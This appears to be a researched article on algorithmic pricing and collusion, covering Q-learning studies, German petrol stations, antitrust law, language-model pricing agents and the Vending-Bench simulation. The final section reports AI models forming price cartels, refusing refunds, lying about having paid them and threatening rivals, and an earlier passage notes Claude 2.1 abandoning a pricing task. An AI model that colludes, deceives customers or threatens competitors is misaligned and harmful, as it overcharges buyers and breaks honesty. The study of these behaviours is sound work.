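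According to the FTC's summary of the research, personalised pricing probably raises profits, helps some customers at the expense of others, and becomes less likely to benefit customers as it grows more sophisticated. This matches the example of the three buyers, who gained slightly when the agent got its first piece of information and lost nearly everything when it got the second. The FTC also cites work by Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou in which customers can be worse off when only some competing sellers can personalise prices than when all or none can.

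A compromise would let sellers use personal data only to lower a posted price. This would keep the discount for the buyer who values the product at 30. But the seller also chooses the posted price, so it could post 89, charge that to the buyer who values the product at 90, and call the other two prices discounts.

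## Competing sellers that learn to keep prices high

A seller that posts a price of 89 and offers discounts risks losing its customers to a rival that charges everyone 50. Britain's insurance regulator also relied on competition among insurers to keep prices for new customers down. This protection disappears if sellers' pricing agents learn not to undercut one another.

In simulations, competing pricing agents can learn to keep prices high without communicating or being told to cooperate. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two Q-learning agents compete in a simulated market, each rewarded only with its own profit. The agents settled on prices well above the competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price.

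### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Each agent sells one product that costs 1 to supply, and both set their prices at the same moment. The share of potential customers who buy from seller 1 is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1 ]

The 2 is the quality of each product, and the final 1 in the denominator stands for people who buy from neither seller. μ, here 0.25, measures how different the products are. With a smaller μ, more customers would switch for a small difference in price. Seller 1's reward is (p₁ − 1)q₁.

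The formula implies the following results, per potential customer, when both sellers charge the same price.

| Both charge | Profit of each seller | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive price) | 0.223 | 0.715 |
| 1.78 | 0.323 | 0.440 |
| 1.92 (highest joint profit) | 0.337 | 0.327 |

If both prices rise from 1.47 to 1.78, the sellers together gain 0.20 and buyers lose about 0.28.

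The agents choose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43 to 1.97. The state is the pair of prices from the previous round, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states and each agent's table has 3,375 entries. The discount factor is 0.95. At first the agents pick prices at random, and in round t they still do so with probability

ε_t = e^(−βt)

In the main experiment, β is 0.000004. After 100,000 rounds an agent still picks its price at random about two times in three, and after a million rounds about one time in fifty. A session ends once both agents' preferred prices in every state have stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings.

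They measured the outcome with the *profit gain*:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit per seller at the end, π_N is the profit at the competitive price, and π_M is the profit if the sellers acted as one monopolist. Δ is therefore 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Δ averaged 0.85 in the main experiment and stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate.

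The result weakens in more complicated markets but doesn't disappear. The profit gain was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. When one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, it was 0.71. Random swings in demand cut it to between 0.70 and 0.80, depending on their size. A competitor that entered and left the market at random reduced the gain most, to below 0.60.

### What happens after a price cut

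High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a poor learner might never discover that a lower price earns more. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one agent in each trained pair to cut its price for a single round, then let both follow their learned policies again.

The table shows the pairs that had settled at 1.78, the most common shared price. It uses the average reactions the researchers report, with profits calculated from the demand formula.

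| Round | Price of the seller forced to cut | Rival's price | Profit of the seller forced to cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.78 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.54 | 0.249 |
| 3 to about 7 | rising | rising | rising |
| Later | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 |

In round 1, the cut attracts customers from the rival and raises the seller's profit by 0.032, or about a tenth. In round 2, the rival drops its price by 13 percent. The first seller could return to 1.78 but stays low too, because it would sell very little at that price. That round alone costs it 0.074 in profit. Both prices climb back over the next few rounds. On average, the cut lowers the seller's total discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent, and more than 95 percent of such cuts across all sessions lost money.

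The agents' response to small price cuts is the most convincing evidence of punishment. If one agent cuts its price slightly, both agents charge even less in the next round before their prices recover. If prices were just drifting back to their old level, they wouldn't fall further first.

The threat of a permanent price war never appeared in the simulations, though economists often use it to model collusion. This is because agents that experiment at random eventually undercut each other by accident, and a permanent war would then trap them both. The agents that did well had learned to restart cooperation.

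### Why a reward for profit is enough

The reward has no term for the rival, high prices or punishment. Punishment affects learning through the future-reward term of the Q-learning update, γ max Q(s′, a′). When an agent cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.58, the next state is the pair (1.58, 1.78). The rival charges about 1.54 in that state, so even the agent's highest Q-value there is low. The Q-value of cutting the price therefore ends up below that of staying at 1.78, although the cut earns more immediately.

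The rival charges 1.54 in that state because trial and error has given this price the highest entry in its table, not because it is defending an agreement. In about half the sessions, each agent's policy was the best response to the other's along the path the prices took, and on average an agent could have improved its discounted profit by only 0.2 percent. Each owner asked for profit and got nearly as much as the other agent's policy allowed, so this is another case of an incomplete reward, one that leaves out the buyers, rather than reward hacking. It is exploitation because buyers pay 1.78 for something both sellers could profitably sell for 1.47, and they have no better alternative.

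Valuing the future held prices down in the shop that lost visitors when it charged too much, but here it makes a high price worth keeping. As γ falls from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain drops from 0.85 to 0.16, and up to 0.12 of that 0.16 could come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest price on the list. At even lower values of γ, the gain rises again slightly, probably because γ also affects how fast the agent learns. Agents that can't observe past prices also price almost competitively, because they can't react to a rival's price cut.

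### High prices by mistake

Agents can also reach high prices without punishment. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) simulates two sellers of identical goods that cost 2 to supply. Customers buy from the cheaper seller if it charges no more than 10, and the sellers split the market if their prices match. The agents have a discount factor of 0 and don't observe past prices, so neither can threaten the other.

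The researchers compared two update rules. Under the first, ordinary Q-learning, the agent corrects only the entry for the price it charged. In 100 runs, the lowest final price was 5.06 and the median was 8.34. Under the second rule, the agent observes the rival's price, calculates what every other price would have earned that round, and corrects all the entries. Every run under this rule settled at 2.13, a competitive price on their list, after about 105 rounds.

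One of their runs helps explain the difference. Both sellers ended at 8.89, where each served half the market and earned about 3.45. Either could have won the whole market and earned 6.79 by charging 8.79. But an agent under the first rule can have a low entry for 8.79 from earlier rounds, when its rival charged less and it sold nothing at that price. These agents always charge the price with the highest entry, so once they settle on 8.89 they never try 8.79 again. The second rule would correct the outdated entry at once.

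Prices fell much further when agents learned using just one economic fact, that a higher price never sells more units, than when they experimented at random. Adding sellers also made high prices less common. When agents used that fact, the final price was above the competitive level in all runs with two sellers, in 72 percent with three, in 20 percent with four and in almost none with ten.

When Asker and colleagues let the agents count future profit and observe past prices, even the second rule led to prices above the competitive level, though much lower than under the first rule. Much of the excess remained when the agents could no longer see past prices, so punishment can't explain all of it.

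Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the two sets of agents explore differently. Asker and colleagues' agents try new prices mainly because every entry starts out too high and falls when tested. The agents in the 2020 study also try prices at random, long after the starting values have stopped mattering. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues argue that with random exploration, agents that update one entry at a time learn genuine collusion. The forced price cuts support this claim for their own agents.

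The distinction matters for the remedy, though a customer pays 8.89 either way. A company whose agent is stuck by mistake could earn more with better software, and buyers would benefit when it upgraded. If the agents have learned to punish each other, a better agent has no such reason to cut its price.

### A century of training

The 2020 agents took about 850,000 rounds to settle at typical settings, or about 97 years if each round lasts an hour. A company could train its agent in a simulator, where a session takes seconds of computing time, but what the agent learns there is mostly specific to the partner it trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent. The gain then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original number of rounds.

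In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) argue more broadly that most of the cooperation reported in the simulations is built into their assumptions. Both sellers must commit to the same algorithm, start it at the same moment, and give it the same settings and list of prices. Yet a seller would have reason to abandon Q-learning, because the first alternative pricing rule the researchers considered earned more. They think this much synchronisation would require an explicit cartel agreement. In their view, competition authorities should worry about software that carries out a cartel's agreement or was written to collude, but needn't yet be very suspicious of other pricing software.

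In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) studies how quickly pricing agents learn to collude. The market is the same as in the 2020 study, but the agents use *soft actor-critic*, which pairs two neural networks much as the exact-price agents on Tmall did. It learns faster than a table-based method because a result at one price also changes the estimates for nearby prices, and because the agent learns where to keep experimenting instead of experimenting equally everywhere.

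Frick also drops the discount factor and has the agents maximise average profit. A discount factor that only slightly reduces the value of profit one round ahead can greatly reduce the value of profit a day ahead if rounds are short. At 0.95 an hour, a profit made 24 hours from now counts for only 29 percent of the same profit made now.

Frick ran 100 simulations of 50,000 rounds each, or about six years of hourly pricing. The profit gain ranged from 10 to 60 percent and averaged about 30. That is far below the 85 percent of the Q-learning agents, and even below the 40 percent or so that sellers would get by choosing prices at random. Frick then made each agent undercut its rival once. In 36 percent of these tests the cut didn't pay. (The paper's summary gives this as 36 percent of simulations, although the test counts the two agents separately.)

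The 36 percent figure needs careful interpretation, because 41 percent of cuts already failed to raise profit after only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the competitive level and there was little extra profit to protect. The rivals' reactions at the end of training are better evidence. When a cut failed to raise profit, the rival typically responded with a low price for one round, and both sellers then gradually returned to high prices. The other cuts usually gained a few hundredths of a percent or less, so a seller had little reason to try them.

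In a side result that may matter more to buyers, Frick found that proximal policy optimisation, another common learning method, reached a profit gain above 80 percent in around 5,000 rounds, or seven months of hourly pricing. It did so by charging high prices whatever the rival did. A competitor that noticed could easily take advantage, but customers would pay the high price until one did.

So slow learning is a weaker objection than it was in 2020, though six years is still a long time to run an agent on real customers. (Sellers that use language models avoid this delay because the models are already trained.) Frick leaves the synchronisation objection largely unanswered, because both sellers still use the same algorithm and start at the same time.

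### Which software would a seller choose?

Two other papers from 2026 ask what happens when companies choose their software, or its settings, with their own profit in mind.

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, compare sellers that include rivals' prices in their estimate of demand with sellers that ignore those prices. Each seller fits a straight line to its past sales, charges the price that would maximise current revenue, and adds a small random change so that it keeps learning. No seller in the model punishes its rivals.

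Ignoring the rival can raise prices by accident. In one of their examples, each seller's demand is

q₁ = 2.5 − p₁ + 0.4 p₂

plus random noise, and supply costs nothing. The competitive price is 1.56, and the price with the highest joint revenue is 2.08. Suppose the two prices happen to rise and fall together. When seller 1 raises its price by 0.10, it ought to lose 0.10 units of sales, but the rival's price rises as well and sends 0.04 back. Seller 1 concludes that customers care less about price than they do and charges more. If seller 2 makes the same mistake and the prices move in perfect step, both end up at 2.08, as if they had formed a cartel.

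This kind of collusion was fragile. When both sellers reduced their experiments at the same pace, prices could settle anywhere between nearly competitive and nearly collusive. When one seller experimented much more than the other, prices settled near the competitive level. Sellers that tracked their rivals' prices also earned more than those that ignored them, so each seller does best to track them, and once all of them do, prices converge to the competitive level. This is encouraging for buyers, but it doesn't rule out learned punishment, because these sellers consider only the current round.

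*Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, October 2026) is less encouraging. It examines how quickly owners would want their algorithms to reach the competitive price, given that the algorithms are certain to end there. In one example, two sellers each choose between a high and a low price. Each earns 8 if both charge the high price and loses 1 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 9 and the other loses 3.

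A seller always earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival charges, so both algorithms gradually shift towards it. But switching to the low price gains a seller only 1 when the rival's price is high, and 2 when it is low. So if one seller's algorithm shifts quickly, the rival's shifts faster too, which shortens the period in which both earn 8. If both sellers start by charging the high price 90 percent of the time and the rival's learning rate is 1, the first seller does best with a rate of about 0.91, of all the learning rates it could choose.

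Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that, in some markets of this type, both companies would settle on moderate learning rates, and neither could gain by changing its own. In markets where undercutting an expensive rival brings the larger gain, both would want to learn as fast as possible. The model is extremely simple, but it shows that judging an algorithm only by its final price leaves out the prices customers pay before then.

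### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) examined what happened to their margins.

The researchers didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred it from each station's behaviour. They looked for *structural breaks* (sudden, lasting changes) in measures that should shift when software starts setting prices, such as how often the price changes. Most of the breaks occurred around the time the software became widely available. Some stations may have changed their pricing for other reasons, and the method would count them as adopters.

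Comparing adopters with other stations could also mislead, because a station might buy software just when its local market was becoming more profitable. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions by each petrol brand's headquarters. A station is more likely to adopt the software if headquarters supports it, but that support should have little to do with conditions in the station's local market.

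In the 2020 version of the study, Assad and the same co-authors reported these effects on margins:

| Local market | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No increase |
| Markets with competing stations, on average | 9% |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | 28% |

Stations without competitors are the most useful comparison, because their margins should also have risen if the software worked by predicting demand better. Margins rose only where stations had rivals, and in markets with two or three stations, only where every station used the software. This suggests that the software weakened competition between them.

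A 28 percent rise in a station's margin raises the pump price by a much smaller percentage. If the margin were 10 cents per litre, it would add just under 3 cents. Every driver who fills up there still pays more for the same petrol.

Margins grew gradually after adoption, over what Frick describes as a couple of years. Frick notes that people who set petrol prices by hand have taken about as long to learn to coordinate. The delay fits the idea that the agents had to learn, and it is hard to explain if someone had programmed the software from the start to keep prices high. But hourly pricing gives only about 17,500 rounds in two years, far fewer than the Q-learning agents needed. Either the stations' software learns much faster than those agents did, or something else raised the margins.

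The prices alone can't show whether the stations' software learned to discourage price cuts. Software that reacts within minutes could discourage them without any learning, because a station gains little from undercutting a rival that will match it almost at once. Two agents could also be stuck at high prices by mistake, as in the simulations by Asker and colleagues. The study also doesn't establish that the stations used reinforcement learning, and the researchers knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software companies or petrol brands. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to examine the software, or at least force a price cut and watch what followed.

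### What antitrust law requires

In June 2026, petrol-pricing software became the subject of a class action in California. The case raises the question of when high prices set by software break the law. Its claims are allegations, so they don't add to the evidence on how such software affects prices.

American antitrust law mainly prohibits agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal statute, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A company that independently matches a rival's high price does not violate Section 1, even if it expects the rival to do the same. California's Cartwright Act also bans combinations that restrain trade. An amendment in force since January 2026 specifically covers *common pricing algorithms*, meaning methods that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data to influence a price. It is illegal to use or distribute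 one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or to coerce someone into adopting the price it recommends. The amendment also makes it easier to bring a case, because the complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

These rules suit cases in which competitors share a supplier. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, an article based on the German study, Clark and Ershov (2023) discuss the possibility that a software company acts as a hub and its customers, the spokes, collude with one another. Contracts, shared data and sales pitches might then provide evidence of an agreement. The case would be harder to prove if stations merely bought the same product and used it independently.

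These rules would probably not cover the two Q-learning agents. The agents belong to separate owners, share no data except public prices, and have no instructions to collude. A court looking for an agreement would find only that each company had asked its agent for more profit. Calvano and colleagues argue that such *tacit collusion* has traditionally been tolerated partly because of a belief that people find it very hard to achieve, and that software may weaken this belief.

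They also point out that an authority investigating a pricing agent could obtain its software, run it in a simulated copy of the market, and repeat the experiment with the forced price cut. Investigators can't rerun last year's market to see how a human manager would have responded to a price cut.

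## How the wording of the goal changes a language model's prices

The Q-learning agents in the previous section took about 850,000 rounds to settle on high prices. A seller can skip that training by giving the job to a language model and telling it in ordinary English what to aim for. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two such agents in the same simulated market. Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 rounds, and how far they rose depended on a few lines of the instructions. (The researchers revised the paper in August 2026 and added tests of a newer model.)

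### Words in place of a reward

A language model that sets prices normally gets its goal from a sentence in its instructions, whereas a Q-learning agent learns from a reward. The model reads its past profits before choosing the next price, but they don't change its weights. It has to interpret the instructions, and its training affects how it does so.

This influence is visible in a model's opening price. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) told four models to maximise long-run profit and allowed any price from 0 to 5. Google's Gemini opened at exactly 3.00 in all 220 cases, and Anthropic's Claude at exactly 2.50. Neither had sales figures yet and the instructions suggested no price, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

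### Two ways to ask for profit

In the market Fish and colleagues used, each unit costs 1 to supply, the competitive price is 1.47, and the two sellers' joint profit is highest at a price of 1.92. Each round, the agent receives its instructions, its unit cost, a price above which nobody will buy, and a record of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit over the last 100 rounds. The model has no other memory of earlier rounds, so it also receives two short files, one of plans and one of insights, that it wrote the round before. It isn't given the demand formula or told that its rival is software. Unlike the vending agents in the next section, it can't send messages.

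The researchers first tried five models in a market with one seller. Only GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three of its runs, so they used it for the main experiment. (Claude 2.1 abandoned two of its three runs. In one refusal it objected that its advice could "manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers".)

They then compared two sets of instructions. Both make it the top priority to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run", and both ask the agent to explore many strategies. The endings differ:

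- The *profit wording* repeats that profit is the primary goal and tells the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability".
- The *undercutting wording* permits "risky or aggressive options" for gathering data and notes that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. It also tells the agent to settle on a strategy only when confident that it is the most profitable.

Neither wording mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars. Each was tested in 21 runs of 300 rounds, with both sellers given the same wording. Over the last 50 rounds, both wordings led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher under the profit wording. Sellers with that wording earned close to the highest possible joint profit, and some charged more than 1.92, the price that maximizes it.

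The table also includes the average results for GPT-5.2, which the researchers tested with the profit wording in February 2026. Profit and surplus are per 100 potential customers, and consumer surplus is calculated from the demand formula as if both sellers charged the average price.

| | Average price | Profit of each seller | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 1.47 | 22.29 | 72 |
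| GPT-4, undercutting wording | 1.69 | 28.62 | 52 |
| GPT-5.2, profit wording | 1.79 | 27.19 | 43 |
| Highest joint profit | 1.92 | 33.75 | 33 |

Even under the undercutting wording, buyers lose more than a quarter of their surplus.

The price gap between the two wordings doesn't come from a difference in what the agents know. When Fish and colleagues asked new agents whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more, those given either wording answered yes 20 times out of 20. But the two texts differ in several ways, so the experiment can't show which phrase matters.

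A test with auctions isolates the effect of wording better because its instructions differ in only one clause, a reminder that is true and fairly obvious in both versions. Bidders made an average profit of 11.5 percent of the item's value when reminded that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6 percent when reminded that higher bids win more often.

The same wording can also affect another model differently. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the pricing experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Over seven runs with each wording, the average price was 1.73 with the profit wording and 1.40, below the competitive price, with the undercutting wording. A regulator who tested the undercutting wording only on DeepSeek would have missed that GPT-4 still overcharged customers with it.

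Fish and colleagues tried to make the agents care less about the future by adding to the undercutting wording that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The average price hardly moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often than before. A lower discount factor had reduced the Q-learning agents' prices, but the added sentence is true for any discount factor below 1, so it gave the language-model agents little reason to change theirs.

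Stating the goal as a number worked better. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote the discount factor into the instructions of agents built on a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Two agents with a factor of 0.95 settled at 1.80 on average, and two with a factor of 0 settled at the competitive price of 1.47. But GPT-5-mini agents with a factor of 0 charged about 1.05, barely above cost and much less than a seller interested only in today's profit should charge. So even a precise objective can produce different prices in different models.

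### Inserting a sentence about price wars

The agents' plan files suggest that they set high prices partly to avoid price wars. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were about avoiding one, and 60 percent of those came from agents with the profit wording. This is only a correlation, and a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

Fish and colleagues therefore devised a test they call *implantation*. They returned a finished run to the start of one of rounds 2 to 13 and replaced one agent's plans with a single sentence, such as advice to avoid drastic price drops because they could lead to a price war. They also emptied the agent's insights file but kept the price history, then had the agent set that round's price again. Repeating this for three sentences, 42 runs, two agents and twelve rounds gave 3,024 new prices. On average, the new prices were 0.039 higher than the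 originals, or about 9 percent of the distance between the competitive price and the price with the highest joint profit.

The increase was 0.058 under the undercutting wording but only 0.020 under the profit wording, possibly because agents with the profit wording were already pricing as if they had read such a sentence.

Deleting the agent's other notes could itself have changed the price. The researchers also ran a version with the same deletions but used sentences that recommend undercutting, and prices fell by 0.038. The deletions can't explain the gap of 0.077 between the two versions, so the text in an agent's plans affects the price it sets.

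The test is weaker evidence of why prices were high in the original runs. The inserted sentences advised keeping prices up, so the test mainly shows that the agent follows its notes. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned price wars. The test also measured single prices early in a run, not the level at which prices settled.

Actual retaliation was also weak. After a rival cut its price by 0.10, an agent with the profit wording lowered its own by about 0.01 in the next round, on average. If agents responded the same way to a lasting cut, a seller that moved from 1.78 to 1.68 would earn roughly 5 percent more, and its rival would lower its price by only about 0.02. For the Q-learning agents, by contrast, nearly every price cut lost money. A language model might respond more strongly to a large cut than these averages suggest. But when the researchers paired one agent of each wording, the agent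 with the undercutting wording charged less and earned more than its rival. The agents seem to have held back from price cuts to avoid price wars, even though their rivals would hardly have retaliated.

### Sellers with different models

Competing shops will often buy pricing software built on different models. Lee simulated this in September 2026 with four sellers and the cheapest current models from four companies. The models received a shortened form of the profit wording, and Lee ran each of eleven combinations 20 times for 200 rounds. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and a price of 2.05 maximizes joint profit. A profit gain of 1 again means perfect collusion.

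| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0.29 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Gemini leads the market to higher prices. It sets the highest opening price, lowers it for about 30 rounds, and then hardly changes it, so a market with two Gemini sellers tends to settle at a high price. The other sellers gain more from this than Gemini does. In the market with two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and that six-cent difference gave DeepSeek about a fifth more profit. Once the market had settled, Gemini cut its price after only about one in five new undercuts. Gemini sellers still earned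 almost twice the competitive profit.

The GPT sellers' prices drifted above the level that maximises joint profit and never settled. Buyers were worse off than they would have been under a cartel, and the sellers earned less than they would have under competition. The model failed at the goal in its instructions rather than exploiting buyers, since nobody profited from the high prices. Two GPT sellers were also enough to keep most mixed markets from settling.

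Buyers did best with one seller of each model, though 3 of those 20 runs still ended near the monopoly profit. Results varied so much between runs that most of the differences between mixed and unmixed markets could be due to chance. Lee kept the models' reasoning to a minimum and expects the ranking to go out of date quickly.

Lee's markets always had four sellers, but Keppo and colleagues varied the number, using the same model for every seller. They report prices 22, 36, 11 and 3 percent above the competitive level with two, three, four and five sellers. The last three figures are too low, so five sellers don't bring prices as close to the competitive level as the 3 percent suggests. Keppo and colleagues measured every market against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers join. The table uses the competitive price for each number of sellers,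 calculated from the demand formula.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

Buyers fared worst with three sellers, who charged exactly the price that maximises their joint profit. That price is a round number, which may have helped them find it. With five sellers, prices never settled within 1,000 rounds. The 1.51 figure is the average of the lowest prices in the final round, so a typical customer could have paid more. Adding sellers eventually helps buyers, but the benefit is smaller than it appears from the published percentages.

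### Regulating the instructions

A ban on telling software to collude would not apply to any of these agents. A careful shopkeeper might write the profit wording without meaning any harm. Asking the model doesn't help either. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, the reply was that it wouldn't.

A regulator could instead require the agents' instructions to include a sentence forbidding collusion, but the evidence on whether this works is conflicting. Such a sentence lowered the average price set by Keppo and colleagues' GPT-5-mini agents from 2.31 to 1.04, almost to cost. When Garra added a warning that an antitrust regulator was watching, DeepSeek's average price under the profit wording fell only from 1.73 to 1.58. In markets where sellers choose quantities instead of prices, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026, *Institutional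 AI*) found that a written ban made no reliable difference over 90 runs with six combinations of models. An outside system that monitored the market and imposed sanctions reduced severe collusion from 50 percent of runs to 5.6 percent.

Even a sentence that works helps only if sellers keep it in the instructions. Keppo and colleagues point out that sellers have little reason to include one and that checking would be difficult. Sellers may also stop writing the instructions themselves. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an automatic search for better instructions that led agents to stable tacit collusion, which carried over to markets they hadn't seen. If a seller ranks candidate instructions by profit, profit becomes a reward again, and the search will tend to drop any sentence that reduces it.

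Prices can also depend on how the language model is used. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two approaches. Agents that set one price every round, after reading the full history of both sellers' prices, could keep prices high. Other agents saw only a summary of their own profits and, every 25 rounds, chose how often to charge each possible price. When these agents competed with each other, prices moved towards the competitive level. The researchers conclude that auditing the instructions and the model isn't enough.

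It would be better for an authority to test the whole set-up by running the seller's model, with its usual instructions and data, in a simulated market, much as it could with a Q-learning agent. Lee's results suggest testing it against several rival models, since an agent may behave well with one and badly with another. The authority would also have to repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions changed.

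Another approach is to make overcharging unprofitable. Garra reduced the agents' profits by a penalty that grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. The agents were not told about the penalty and saw only lower profits, yet the average price under the profit wording fell to 1.51, lower than with the warning. However, the penalty formula uses the competitive price, which is known in a simulation but would be hard to establish in a real market.

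Authorities would also have trouble deciding whom to penalise. Lee notes that the seller who leads prices up gains relatively little, while the seller who gains most may never have raised its price. In the market with Gemini and DeepSeek, every owner could truthfully say they had asked only for profit.

### Entry, regulators and alert buyers

These simulations may make collusion easier than it is in a real market, where high profits attract new sellers, regulators investigate, and customers notice when they are paying too much. Fish and colleagues accept that their market leaves out many real-world complexities.

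The penalty experiment partly answers the question about regulators. To test entry, Garra added a third seller that charged a random price close to 1.47. The other two, with the profit wording, then charged about 1.33 on average, below that market's competitive price of 1.39. This is encouraging, but the new seller ignored its rivals and couldn't learn to cooperate with them. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, where the third seller was another copy of the same language model, prices rose. Entry may therefore do little for buyers if the new seller uses the same kind of software as the existing ones.

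Buyers in the market that Fish and colleagues used respond only to current prices. If both sellers raise their price from 1.47 to 1.92, the share of potential customers who buy nothing rises from about 6 to 27 percent. But buyers never wait for a better price or avoid a seller that overcharged them before. Either habit would make high prices less profitable.

Comparing prices more carefully wouldn't protect customers when every seller keeps its prices high. In the markets Bichler and colleagues simulated, the products were identical and every customer bought from the cheapest seller, but some pairs of language models still kept prices well above cost.

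## AI agents running a simulated vending business for profit

The language models in the previous section could only set a price. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems, has models run a whole simulated business. The models haggle with suppliers, receive complaints and, in one version, exchange emails with competitors. Some have used those emails to form *cartels*, explicit agreements between sellers to keep prices up. Some have also refused refunds to customers who bought faulty goods. Others had the same goal but did neither.

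### One vending machine for one year

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and pays $2 a day for the spot. It finds suppliers online, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), an earlier, simpler version, tested whether models could stay coherent through a long and fairly easy job. Every model failed in some runs, for instance because it forgot its orders or misread a delivery schedule. The second version adds suppliers that may overcharge, try a bait and switch, or go out of business, and unhappy customers who demand refunds.

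The instructions tell the agent to "maximize profits and your bank account balance" over the simulated year, and make this its main goal. They continue: "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance" when the year is over. (Some discussions of the results quote a blunter order, to do "whatever it takes" to maximise the balance. Given how much a few words changed GPT-4's prices, that difference could matter.)

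Andon Labs' list of what affects sales in the simulation includes the weather, the season, the day of the week and the price, but not how the seller treated earlier customers. If past treatment has no effect, a refund costs money and earns nothing, so even an agent that plans a year ahead has no reason to pay it.

In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, each agent runs its own machine at the same location. The agents can email, trade with and pay one another, but each gets its own score. According to TechFeed, they know their rivals are AI models but not which models, because they all use human pseudonyms. They can also report one another to "management", but management never stepped in. Every report received the same reply, "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon", according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

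### Five models from February to June

Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 set a record when running alone, finishing with $8,017.59 on average. The previous best was $5,478.16, by Google's Gemini 3. In the Arena, where it competed with other agents, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes the model as writing, "My pricing coordination worked!" It also avoided paying refunds, and in some cases lied about having paid them.

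OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then competed in the Arena against Claude Opus 4.7, the next Anthropic model. Both received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. GPT-5.5 made more money even though it paid all of them and Opus 4.7 paid none, but it also joined price cartels. The result doesn't establish that honesty is more profitable, since Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 to GPT-5.5's $7,524 when each model ran its machine alone.

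Opus 4.8, from May, behaved better and earned less, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggests that the lower earnings had little to do with ethics. The model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership" that sounded worthless. It paid roughly twice as much for stock, often left the machine mostly empty, and refused to cut the price of its Coke after sales had stopped. It also did much better when the testers lowered its reasoning effort by one level, possibly because it then lost track of its own history less often.

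Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with rivals, though less often than its predecessors. In one run it accepted a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent. It also threatened rivals who undercut the agreed price, warning that one of them "would bleed out first" in a price war. It could make such threats by email, without the hundreds of thousands of rounds that the Q-learning agents needed to learn to punish price cuts.

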